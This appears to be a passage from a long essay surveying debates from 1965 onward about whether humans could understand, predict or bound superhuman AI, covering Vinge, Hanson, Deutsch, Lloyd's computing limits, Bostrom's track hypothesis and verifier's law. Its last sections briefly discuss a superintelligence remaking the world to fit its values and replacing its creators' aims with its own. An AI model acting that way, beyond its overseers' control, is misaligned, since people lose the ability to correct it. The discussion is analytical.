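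Watts's wisher cannot describe the surprise in advance, because then it would not surprise them. They can say less about what they want than the engineers, who could at least say what an ice-proof coating had to do. The time limit suggests that the wisher would still object to some surprises, and so can still roughly recognise a bad result.

The wish to be surprised is also entirely human, and it may be very old. People could always want surprises, but each surprise would have to be different from the last. In this case, a fixed desire leads technology towards results that people have not imagined.

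Whether surprises can exceed human imagination depends on where they come from. In the dreams, the dreamer invents them and forgets doing so, so they need not go beyond what a human could imagine. A jinni that thought no better than its master could still surprise him by keeping its plans secret. To give him something no human could have thought of, it would need an imagination of its own or a lot of luck.

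## Whether humans could understand what superhuman minds do, 1965 to 1998 and since

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, his name for a superintelligence, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge later quoted this passage.

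The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 1998 that designers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new machine may be cleverer than the last but face a harder task. Progress might then be steady instead of explosive. Even steady progress could eventually produce machines far above the human level, though, and people would still have to make sense of what those machines did.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He assumed that people could understand what it told them, but his argument does not show whether they could. People can understand some things they could not have created, as most readers of a good novel do.

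### Vinge's wall

Vinge drew a more disturbing conclusion in his 1993 essay. He wrote that "hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Vinge told the journalist Kevin Kelly, in a remark that Elon University has archived, that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". This is the *unknowability claim*, that humans cannot understand or predict what superhuman minds would do.

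He based the claim mainly on differences in the kind of mind rather than its speed. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would ever arrive at a human insight. At a million times normal speed, it would live a thousand years in under nine hours, but it would presumably still be a dog's mind. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, perhaps one that could copy and merge parts of itself, or grow and shrink to suit the problem.

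The philosopher Max More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If someone brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, they could explain the modern world to him in a day or two. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought people could understand earlier technical progress once someone explained it, as Twain could, but that the singularity would leave them as unable to understand as the goldfish.

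Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Superhuman minds would differ from people roughly as people differ from goldfish.
2. A goldfish cannot understand people, however patiently anyone explains.
3. So people could not understand superhuman minds.

Nobody is likely to dispute step 2. The problem is step 1, whose comparison works only if people lack something that superhuman minds have, and lack it as badly as a goldfish lacks whatever it needs to understand people.

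### The 1998 exchange

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered each of them. Good was invited but was not among the thirteen. The discussion then moved for two weeks to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology debated it. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, but he noticed that the most common complaint this time was about unknowability.

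Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison. He doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand anything far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between very restricted systems and general ones that can express a wide range of claims. A goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it seems incapable of abstract thought about anything, a limitation people don't share. Hanson added that even some really stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail.

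A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, gives another reason to distrust ranking minds on a single scale. Such a scale puts a narrow AI system below people even when it beats them at its own task, because it can do little else. This only partly helps Hanson's case, because if minds can't be ranked in order, a superhuman one might be strange as well as clever, and so harder to understand.

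His argument also has a gap. Goldfish fail to understand people because they lack abstract thought, but it doesn't follow that every creature with abstract thought can understand every other. A six-year-old has language and some ability to think abstractly, but still cannot follow a proof in calculus. Most six-year-olds could learn to as they grow up, while adults would need technology to develop further in that way.

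Hanson answered that individuals have limits but humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand things that no member does. For example, each engineer who works on an airliner understands a part of it, and together they understand the whole aircraft. But someone first had to divide the aircraft into parts small enough for one engineer to understand, and a superhuman mind's thoughts might not be divisible in that way. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only points that gave him the opposite intuition.

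On the mailing list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether the comparison with animals supports Vinge. Hal Finney, a programmer, noted that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little that they fail to understand people. He asked instead whether an insect's built-in model of the world still works when there are people in it, and often it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people chase butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have done very well around people. Similarly, people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without having any idea what those minds were thinking.

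This modest claim seems right but is less comforting than it sounds. Insects acquired their models over a very long history of living near large animals, in which those with bad models tended to die. People would have no such history with superhuman minds. The models also fail when humans do something new, such as spraying insecticide, which a butterfly can't avoid just by keeping away from large animals.

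More fully expected people to build machines with human-level intelligence, but saw no reason why those machines should quickly produce something drastically better. A human-like mind running very fast would still have a limited imagination and a limited ability to handle long chains of reasoning. It would also need cooperation from slower minds and have to wait for experiments. If a project took six months of thought and then six months of growing a crop, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about 16 seconds but still wait six months for the crop.

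Delays like that would give people more time to see what a fast mind was doing. They might still not understand it, just as a laboratory technician can follow instructions without knowing what the experiment is for. Vinge also doubted that such minds would depend on people for long. In reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, he said that transcendent creatures would probably soon have their own infrastructure and need little from the people who stayed behind.

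More's fast thinker is also only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. If it thinks like a human, we should expect its imagination to have human limits. More doubted that anyone could soon build a different kind of mind, but he gave no reason to think that such a mind would have the same limits.

### Vinge's partial retreat

Vinge softened his position to what he called a mild form of it, the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found the new wording hard to object to and thought that the main issue was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that the world might be very hard to picture after another billion years of progress, whereas Vinge was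 suggesting that it could become so within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Vinge had also begun to take seriously a more ordinary kind of superhuman. The self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of their mind. Perhaps a superhuman mind would have a self-aware part no deeper than a human's, but extraordinarily good "intuition" because it did an enormous amount of unconscious work.

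A being like that might be easy to talk to but unable to explain its best ideas, just as people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it. On this view, superhuman minds would be less alien, but people might still be unable to follow their reasoning.

Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version, and on 19 September he told Finney and colleagues that the coming change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. By then Hanson had given up on a focused debate. As far as he could tell, Vinge's "singularity" just meant that big changes would come when superhumans did.

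### Moves, results and reasons

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "unknowable", which could mean any of three things. People might be unable to predict what a superhuman mind will do, to predict what will result, or to understand what it did even afterwards, with the whole record in front of them. In chess, these problems clearly occur separately.

Chess players have ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a formula that turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast:

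expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss 0. If d is 400, 10^(−d/400) is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over ten games, that player should score about nine points.

The weaker player can calculate the expected score before the match and still have no idea what the opponent's twentieth move will be. A wider rating gap makes the result easier to forecast. A player's expected score is 0.5 against an equal opponent and 0.99 against one rated 800 points lower.

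The weaker player will guess some of the moves, because some are obvious. For example, a player who has just lost a queen will usually take the other queen if they can. But if the weaker player has a 90% chance of guessing each move correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 of the opponent's moves in a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Vinge law*, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making those moves themselves. Someone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict its exact moves, although they may be able to predict that it will win.

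The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this idea into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all of its decisions.

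The proof depends on the word "every". People might still be able to predict most of a superintelligence's decisions, including all those it makes in simple situations. In noughts and crosses, a child can tell where a superintelligence that wants to avoid losing will play when its opponent is about to complete a row. Predictions can also be useful without being certain. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, gave the example of the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure of the result, but people had good reason to think Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole.

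Chess results are unusually easy to forecast because everyone knows what counts as winning and a rating sums up a player's earlier games. A new superhuman mind would have no such record, and people might not know its aims unless they could infer them from its creators' values, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 1998. If they did not know its aims, they would learn very little from being told that it would probably succeed.

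Understanding a game afterwards is usually easier than predicting it, because the weaker player can go back to a puzzling move, try the alternatives and see what would have gone wrong. But this doesn't always work. Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, and in a few of these the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. People can use a database of the solutions to check that each move keeps the win, but even very strong players often cannot explain why a move hundreds of moves from the end is better than another that looks much the same.

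### Running a program and understanding it

Another member of the mailing list, Damien Sullivan (1998), argued in a post headed *Re: The Singularity* that people often confuse failing to predict the future with failing to imagine it. People in 1798 could not predict what 1898 would be like. That kind of failure is normal, and being wrong is part of a science fiction writer's job. Vinge's wall would be worse, because writers could not even imagine the possibilities. Sullivan thought that they could imagine many, that one of these might be close to the truth, and that whatever happened would very likely be explainable to people.

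Sullivan's reason came from Turing's work in the 1930s. He wrote, "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." A universal Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, one step at a time. So if a superhuman AI is a computer program, a person could work through it by hand.

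He accepted that other minds could be faster and have more memory than human minds, as a new computer does compared with an old one, but not that any mind could surpass people the way a computer surpasses a wristwatch. That would require something beyond universal computation, and he saw no evidence of it.

Sullivan's argument holds only if working through a program by hand amounts to understanding it. The philosopher John Searle had given a reason to doubt this in 1980, though he was arguing that computers do not understand anything. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules in English. The answers are excellent, but the man has no idea what they mean. A person who worked through a superhuman mind with pencil and paper could easily follow every step without understanding what the mind was doing.

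If a machine carries out 10^15 steps a second, a person who works through one step a second would need more than 30 million years to follow one second of its thought. Sullivan conceded that detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. Such late understanding would be little better than none for someone who has to decide next week what to do about a superhuman mind.

The physicist David Deutsch made a stronger argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any other being can. His argument has roughly three premises: the human brain is a universal computer, its only limits are speed and memory, which people can extend with technology, and there is no level of ability to create explanations above the human one. He concludes that no being could have a superior kind of explanation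 that people could never learn.

Deutsch avoids Searle's problem because he is talking about explanations rather than blind rule-following, and someone who grasps a good explanation of something understands it. But his third premise is much harder to establish than the corresponding fact about computers. Turing defined his machines precisely and showed how one of them could imitate all the others. Nobody has given a comparable proof for explanations, partly because nobody has defined "explanation" as precisely.

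An explanation could also be too long for anyone to take in. Someone who read 50 pages an hour, 8 hours a day for 60 years, would get through about 8.8 million pages, so a billion-page explanation would take about 114 such lifetimes. Deutsch reasonably answers that people could give themselves more memory and speed, but the people who then understood the explanation would not be quite the ones Vinge was writing about.

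Vinge had thought about this possibility. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he still placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, but said the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way. When he first used the word "singularity" in front of the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982, Moravec objected that the change would look perfectly smooth to anyone taking part, and told him, "I intend to ride that curve."

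In 1998 Vinge doubted that whoever finished such a ride would be the same person in any useful sense. A four-cell embryo grows into a child, but it seems odd to say that the embryo came to understand the world. If Moravec's successor differed from him as much as a child differs from an embryo, its understanding would hardly show that humans can understand superhuman minds.

Physicist David Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) also challenges Deutsch's optimism. Wolpert argues partly from evolution. Many species have abilities that require very complicated machinery, such as finding their way by reflected light, fighting off a huge range of microbes, or picking out one sound from several, but high levels of abstract intelligence are rare. One simple explanation is that the benefits of abstract intelligence to an animal usually don't outweigh its disadvantages.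 If so, there's little reason to expect that natural selection gave humans enough of it to grasp everything. Wolpert also suspects that human language, and the mathematics formulated in it, may be too limited to capture some of what exists.

The evolutionary argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Natural selection did not shape people to do quantum mechanics, yet physicists can do it. A mind that evolved to gossip and track game might turn out to be general by accident, which is roughly what Hanson and Deutsch think happened. Wolpert's suspicion about language is also very hard to support with evidence. He can't give an example of something that people are unable to conceive of, because anyone who understood the example would have conceived of it. So the strong form of the unknowability claim remains a live possibility, but little more.

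### Where the wall would stand

It may not matter who is right, though, for the argument that human imagination limits technology. According to the strong unknowability claim, superhuman minds would have ideas that humans cannot imagine and would act on them. If they used any of those ideas to build something, human imagination would not be limiting technology, so someone who accepts the claim cannot also think that it will.

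If Vinge is right, human imagination limits what people can forecast, but not what technology can do. A technology can work even if those who depend on it don't understand it.

Deutsch's view doesn't support the claim that human understanding limits technology. If people can in principle understand everything, then technology can produce only things that humans could understand, but this rules nothing out. The mild claim that Vinge and Hanson more or less agreed on doesn't support a limit either, since progress can be harder to understand without being slower or smaller.

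If people refused to use what they could not understand, that would limit what technology achieved but not what it could achieve, and only while humans decided what to use. People have often been willing to use things they did not understand, however. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists are still working out exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Patients accepted ether because they did not want to feel the knife, and they could tell afterwards whether they had felt it. Although Vinge wrote of walls, he once suggested that superhuman minds might reach any goal that a human could state and objectively measure.

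## Whether every goal a human can state could be reached, 1998 to the present

In the same 1998 exchange, Vinge recalled his older idea that after a singularity perhaps "any Human-statable goal whose success can be objectively measured would be attainable". He wasn't sure whether he had said this himself or given the line to a character, which he thought was always safer. The next step in the argument was the question "So, what do you do after that, Human?"

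If he was right, people would no longer need to know how to do anything. Someone who didn't understand the immune system could ask for a vaccine that prevents 99% of malaria cases and get it. People would mainly contribute goals, and would be in trouble only if they ran out of them or stated them badly.

The idea implies that machines could reach every goal of a certain kind, but they might also reach goals that no human could put into words. It would set an upper limit only if machines attempted nothing beyond what humans ask for.

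The requirement that people can objectively measure success also excludes more goals than it seems to. Living forever is an example, because a calendar could measure how long someone had lived but not whether they were still the same person. Vinge told another contributor that he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that he would have to become something much greater to live a million or a billion.

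### Goals that nature rules out

Vinge was replying to Michael Nielsen, who wanted people to study what even a dominant AI could not do. Nielsen's examples included sending signals faster than light, copying an unknown quantum state and solving the Succinct Circuit Value problem.

Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Suppose a spaceship leaves Earth at 80% of the speed of light. Each side then finds that the other's clock runs at 60% of the normal rate. Ten hours after departure, someone on Earth sends the ship an instantaneous question. By Earth's reckoning, the ship's clock then shows 6 hours. The crew reply at once, also instantaneously, but by the ship's reckoning only 3.6 hours have passed on Earth. The answer therefore arrives 6.4 hours before the question is sent, and the person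 on Earth could read it and decide not to ask. Nielsen concluded that faster-than-light signals are very likely impossible, partly because nobody has any evidence of them.

The rule against copying comes from quantum mechanics. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of them, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Whatever a device does to 0 and to 1 separately, it does to both parts of a combination. Suppose a copier turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, as it should. Given the combination, it produces

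a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

but two real copies of the combination would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These match only if a or b is zero, which means the original was a plain 0 or 1. So no machine can copy every quantum state. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, using facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this to mean that people who have the right laws of physics may not yet know what those laws rule out.

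The problem Succinct Circuit Value can be solved in principle but would take too long in practice. A logic circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in 0s and 1s and puts out a 0 or a 1. If the whole circuit is written down, a computer can easily work out its final output by going through it gate by gate. In the succinct version, each gate has a number, and the computer gets only a short set of rules for finding a gate's type and inputs from that number. If gate numbers have 100 binary digits, a few pages of rules can describe a circuit with 2^100 gates, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A supercomputer that handled 10^18 gates a second would need about 40,000 years to go through them all.

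Some of these circuits have shortcuts, but mathematicians have proved that no method is fast for all of them on an ordinary computer. (Nielsen wrote that the proof covers quantum computers too. That is widely believed, but it seems to be unproved.)

Vinge agreed that these were clear goals that nobody could reach, but added that "extreme successes are possible". He also told Sullivan he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

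People have imagined faster-than-light travel for about a century and want it. When physics forbids something that people can already picture, a better imagination won't help. Imagination could still hold technology back in other cases, because there may be many possible devices that nobody has thought of, as there were before X-rays were discovered.

We should also be a little careful about declaring things impossible. Vinge suggested to Benford that some apparently immutable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions, as they did for Clarke's failed forecasters.

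### The fastest possible computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. He started from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin about how quickly a bit can flip. *Spacetime foam* (2008) proves the theorem in a few lines.

A quantum system changes only if its state combines several energies, and the parts with more energy oscillate faster. Let pₙ be the share of the state that has energy Eₙ, counting the lowest energy as zero. Two sums describe how much the state still overlaps with its starting state after a time t:

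C = Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and D = Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. At the start, C is 1 and D is 0. When a bit has flipped completely, the new state has no overlap with the old one, so C and D are both zero.

For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = Eₙt/ħ, multiplying by pₙ and adding up all the parts gives

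C ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + D)

where E is the average energy. If C and D are both zero, 2Et/πħ must be at least 1, so the flip takes at least πħ/2E seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc². If all of that energy went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because a thousand processors would each have a thousandth of the energy and run a thousandth as fast.

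Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10 billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts to correct them, roughly the power output of the Sun. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) confirm that longer computations need more resources for error correction, however rare the errors are. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with its atoms intact, might perform about 10^40 operations a second.

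Even the theoretical limit that energy sets on computing speed is less firm than it looks. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that could carry out any number of operations in roughly the time that a system of the same energy needs to flip one bit. It spreads its internal clock over a huge number of steps at once, so the whole computation passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the timings are linked, so the operations still happen in order.

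This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how fast a system can move between distinguishable states. But Lloyd's speed limit follows from it only with further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for sending it. In Jordan's basic design, the clock needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so a longer computation needs a bigger machine.

Other physical effects could lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it a thousand times lower for computers that perform many operations at once and a billion times lower for those that perform one at a time.

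Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the human brain at about 10^16 calculations a second. Even the ordinary-matter computer would exceed that by a factor of about 10^24, if we can compare the two kinds of operation at all. A shortage of possible computing power seems very unlikely to stop such a machine from curing a disease.

But greater speed helps little with some problems. Takahashi notes that the work a problem requires often grows exponentially with its size. In the circuit problem, each extra binary digit in the gate numbers can double the number of gates. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 5 × 10^32 times faster than the supercomputer, yet in the same time it could handle gate numbers only about 109 digits longer. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed no more than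 about 10^120 operations in its history. A circuit whose gate numbers have 400 binary digits can contain more gates than that, yet its description could fit in a pamphlet.

### Whether everything possible gets built

Even if physics allows a technology, someone still has to develop it. Nick Bostrom has argued, in works including *The Future of Humanity*, that someone eventually will. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he conjectures that if people keep doing research and development, they will eventually acquire every capability that physics permits. He meant important, basic capabilities rather than every possible gadget. If he is right and the work continues, civilisation will reach *technological maturity*, having developed nearly all the useful technology that physics allows.

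The conjecture contradicts the imagination limit because it covers whatever physics allows, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The main argument for it is that neglected technologies become easier to develop. As general knowledge and tools improve, work that once needed a national programme may need only a small team, and later one curious person with a few spare days. If development continues for long enough, someone will probably attempt the work.

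This could fail in at least two ways. A technology might obey every law of physics and still require more resources than any civilisation could have, like a machine that solves the largest circuit problems. It might also depend on an earlier invention that seems pointless by itself, so nobody makes that invention. Takahashi gives a mild example, saying that there would have been no telephone without the microphone. He assumes that people will realise any technology that physics permits if they invest enough resources, but adds that economic or other benefits determine which technologies get those resources.

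The conjecture is harder to use against the desire limit because it applies only if development continues, and some people who expect human desires to limit technology think it won't. In Bernal's golden age of dancing and singing, for example, hardly anyone would do research. Anyone who cites the conjecture against a person who expects that future is assuming that development will continue, which is the point in dispute.

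The conjecture is also nearly impossible to test. It has no time limit, so a technology that nobody has built after a million years might still arrive later. A clear counterexample would be a technology that physics allows but no amount of effort would produce, and it's hard to see how anyone could be sure they had found one.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

A maximum possible intelligence, if there is one, might put some otherwise attainable goals out of reach. But people would first have to know what "more intelligent" means. In September 1998, Hal Finney asked on the mailing list whether the goal of superhuman intelligence was well defined. If one machine designs a better machine, Finney wrote, there must be some objective way to tell that the new machine is better, and it has to be better at something besides designing the next one. He thought IQ tests would probably be good enough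 in the early stages.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used a more general measure that he had developed with Shane Legg, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure averages an agent's expected performance across every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight. The result is always between 0 and 1. An imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it because it would need infinite computing power.

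In some small worlds, performance clearly has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses and takes every chance to win can't be improved on, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thought that the universe might contain just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not enough for a perfect Go player.

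A maximum score doesn't imply a maximum achievement, though. Suppose a simple environment has 90% of the weight and a complex one has 10%. An agent that performs perfectly in the simple environment and scores 0.1 in the complex one gets 0.91 overall. An agent that also performs perfectly in the simple environment but scores 0.9 in the complex one gets 0.99. The overall scores are close, but the second agent does nine times as well in the complex environment, which would be an enormous difference if that environment contained medicine and engineering. Hutter made the related point that a tiny advantage in a competition can decide who gets everything.

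Hutter doubted that humans are near the maximum possible intelligence but said he could not rule it out. If they are, machines might be more intelligent than people and still be comprehensible to them, as Hanson expected. If humans are far below the maximum, machines could improve enormously before it limited them. In either case, the maximum would depend on mathematics and physics, not on what humans can imagine.

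### When a goal points the wrong way

In the ice-proof coating example, a machine found the answer by testing all 1,000,000 recipes. But if a recipe has 200 ingredients, each in one of ten possible amounts, there are 10^200 recipes, more than any computer could ever test. A machine then has to choose which to try, and the obvious way is to try recipes similar to those that have come closest to the goal so far.

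The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that this can be a bad idea. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) describes simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and a program improved the networks by a kind of artificial evolution, copying the best ones with random changes.

One version of the program favoured the robots that finished closest to the goal, measured in a straight line. The other version, called *novelty search*, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new, measured by how far each robot's final position was from the nearest positions where other robots had finished.

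The harder maze was deceptive. If the goal is 3 metres away on the other side of a wall, and the only way around takes a robot 10 metres from the goal before it turns back, a robot that drives into the wall and stays there scores better than one that has found the right corridor. Goal-directed search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. In an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 trials, compared with about 56,000 for goal-directed search.

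Lehman and Stanley later argued that ambitious goals often mislead people in the same way, because the steps towards them don't resemble them. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephone equipment, and the tubes later made electronic computers possible. Someone in 1905 who funded only research that looked like progress towards a computer might have ignored vacuum tubes.

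The maze is weaker evidence for this broad conclusion than it seems from the scores. Its outer walls confined the robots to a small space, so a program that kept looking for new places was bound to visit most of them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could wander outside, novelty search rarely reached the goal and did little better than its rival. In 2019 Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argued that, in the long run, novelty search behaves much like picking outcomes evenly at random from everything the robots can do. Such sampling works well in a small maze, but not in a space of 10^200 recipes.

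The experimenters had also decided what counted as new. They compared where the robots finished, which matters in a maze, rather than, say, how often their wheels turned. So the search relied on some human judgment about what was interesting, even though it had no goal. Many later methods combine the two approaches. MAP-Elites, for example, keeps the best solution it has found of each kind, so it rewards both variety and quality.

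Lehman and Stanley still used the goal in their experiment to tell when a robot had succeeded. A goal can be a poor guide for a search and still be a good test of the result. Vinge's idea requires the goal only as a test, because a superintelligence that realised it would fail by aiming directly at someone's stated goal could deliberately explore without aiming at it, and check everything it found against the goal.

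### Results that are easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) made a claim about present-day AI that centres on how hard tasks are to check. He noted that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Wei's example was a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes five seconds to propose but would take years to test for whether it was good for people.

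What he calls *verifier's law* is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system makes many attempts and a score for each one determines how the system changes. No score means no learning. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
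- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The check closely tracks how good a solution really is.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score well, suits problems of this kind. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Nobody has to imagine the best arrangement, since a computer can measure any proposal and rank it against the others. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. Recent AI results in mathematics, where computers can check many proofs line by line, fit his view reasonably well.

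Wei's condition is similar to Vinge's but much stricter. Vinge required only that people could objectively measure success, and a fifty-year diet trial meets that requirement. For Wei, a test that takes fifty years is nearly useless, because a system that learns from its attempts needs thousands or millions of results. A superintelligence might need far fewer, and if it could simulate human bodies accurately, it might need no trial at all. But anyone who wanted to confirm the simulation's accuracy would still have to wait for results from some real people on the diet.

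Wei also says that a task must be possible to solve, which deals with Nielsen's examples but makes the law less informative. Finding the two primes behind a 600-digit number is possible and the answer is easy to check, yet nobody has a practical way to do it with today's computers. Wei could reply, and it seems right, that the task lacks his fifth property because a wrong guess gives no hint about how close it was. A quick, objective test is then not enough to make a goal reachable, because the test must also show a learner which direction to try next. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a score that ranked every attempt gave the wrong direction.

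His evidence also includes few hard-to-check tasks, so it offers little indication of whether AI does worse on them. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but he also says that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify and that tests that are hard to score rarely become popular. He gives no unit for ease of training or for verifiability, so "proportional" is best taken loosely. Still, his explanation of why checking matters is plausible, whatever the exact relationship is.

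People can make some tasks easier to check. Wei mentions that someone can write a good set of tests before asking for a computer program, and then check any version of the program in moments. Someone who worries that a program might run forever could likewise refuse to accept one without a proof that it will stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but this person doesn't need one. They can reject any program they can't check, though this means also rejecting some that would have worked.

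The hardest property to guarantee is that the check tracks what people really want. Wiener's bottle factory had an excellent check, because anyone can count bottles, but more intelligence would only have bankrupted the owner sooner. Vinge's promise covers the goal a person states, so it doesn't protect against stating the wrong one.

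## Whether fixed values would fix the outcome, 1998 to the present

A machine that only grants requests depends on people to think of them. A superintelligence might instead have lasting values and act on them without being asked. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas, Nick Bostrom argued that knowing those values might be enough to predict roughly where the world would end up.

### The track hypothesis

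Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody could tell which present actions would make it better, so there would be no point in trying. He suggested an alternative, the *track hypothesis*, which runs roughly like this:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values. The likeliest values are those that many of the most influential people hold at the time.
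2. Unless its creators make a serious mistake, the superintelligence will have the values they intended, and it will not change the most fundamental ones.
3. Its advanced technology will let it remake the world to suit those values.
4. The world will therefore settle into the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.

Bostrom called each of these end states an attractor and the course of events leading to it a track. For example, a superintelligence that valued only pleasure would spread through space and turn the matter it reached into whatever structures produced the most pleasure.

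He admitted that people might know which value would win and still know little about the future. Computing which physical structure contains the most pleasure might be very hard. Even someone who had worked it out might be unable to imagine living in such a world, because nobody has experienced anything close to that much pleasure.

If the track hypothesis is right, human desire could limit the outcome even though human imagination would not. The creators' values would determine which possible world came about, even if no human could picture that world. But only the desires of the people who happened to be in charge when superintelligence arrived would matter, which is close to Bertrand Russell's view that science serves whoever holds power.

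Step 4 requires the values to determine a best state, and some values don't. Suppose a superintelligence wants people to keep making their own decisions. That value concerns how history proceeds, and many different histories would satisfy it. The superintelligence's creators might also have inconsistent values. If they rank A above B, B above C and C above A, no state is best.

The hypothesis also works best if there is only one superintelligence, or if all of them agree. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent superintelligences competing. If two had different values and equal power, they might divide the universe or fight over it, and neither would get the world it most wanted.

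### Whether greater intelligence brings better aims

Step 2 would fail if a superintelligence realised that its creators' values were wrong and adopted better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, expected something like this in 1998. In his contribution to the exchange, he argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good, and more likely to act on it. He conceded that he could be disastrously wrong if morality was not a matter of truth. Vinge felt strong emotional sympathy with Yudkowsky's comments and took this as a reason to be careful about accepting them.

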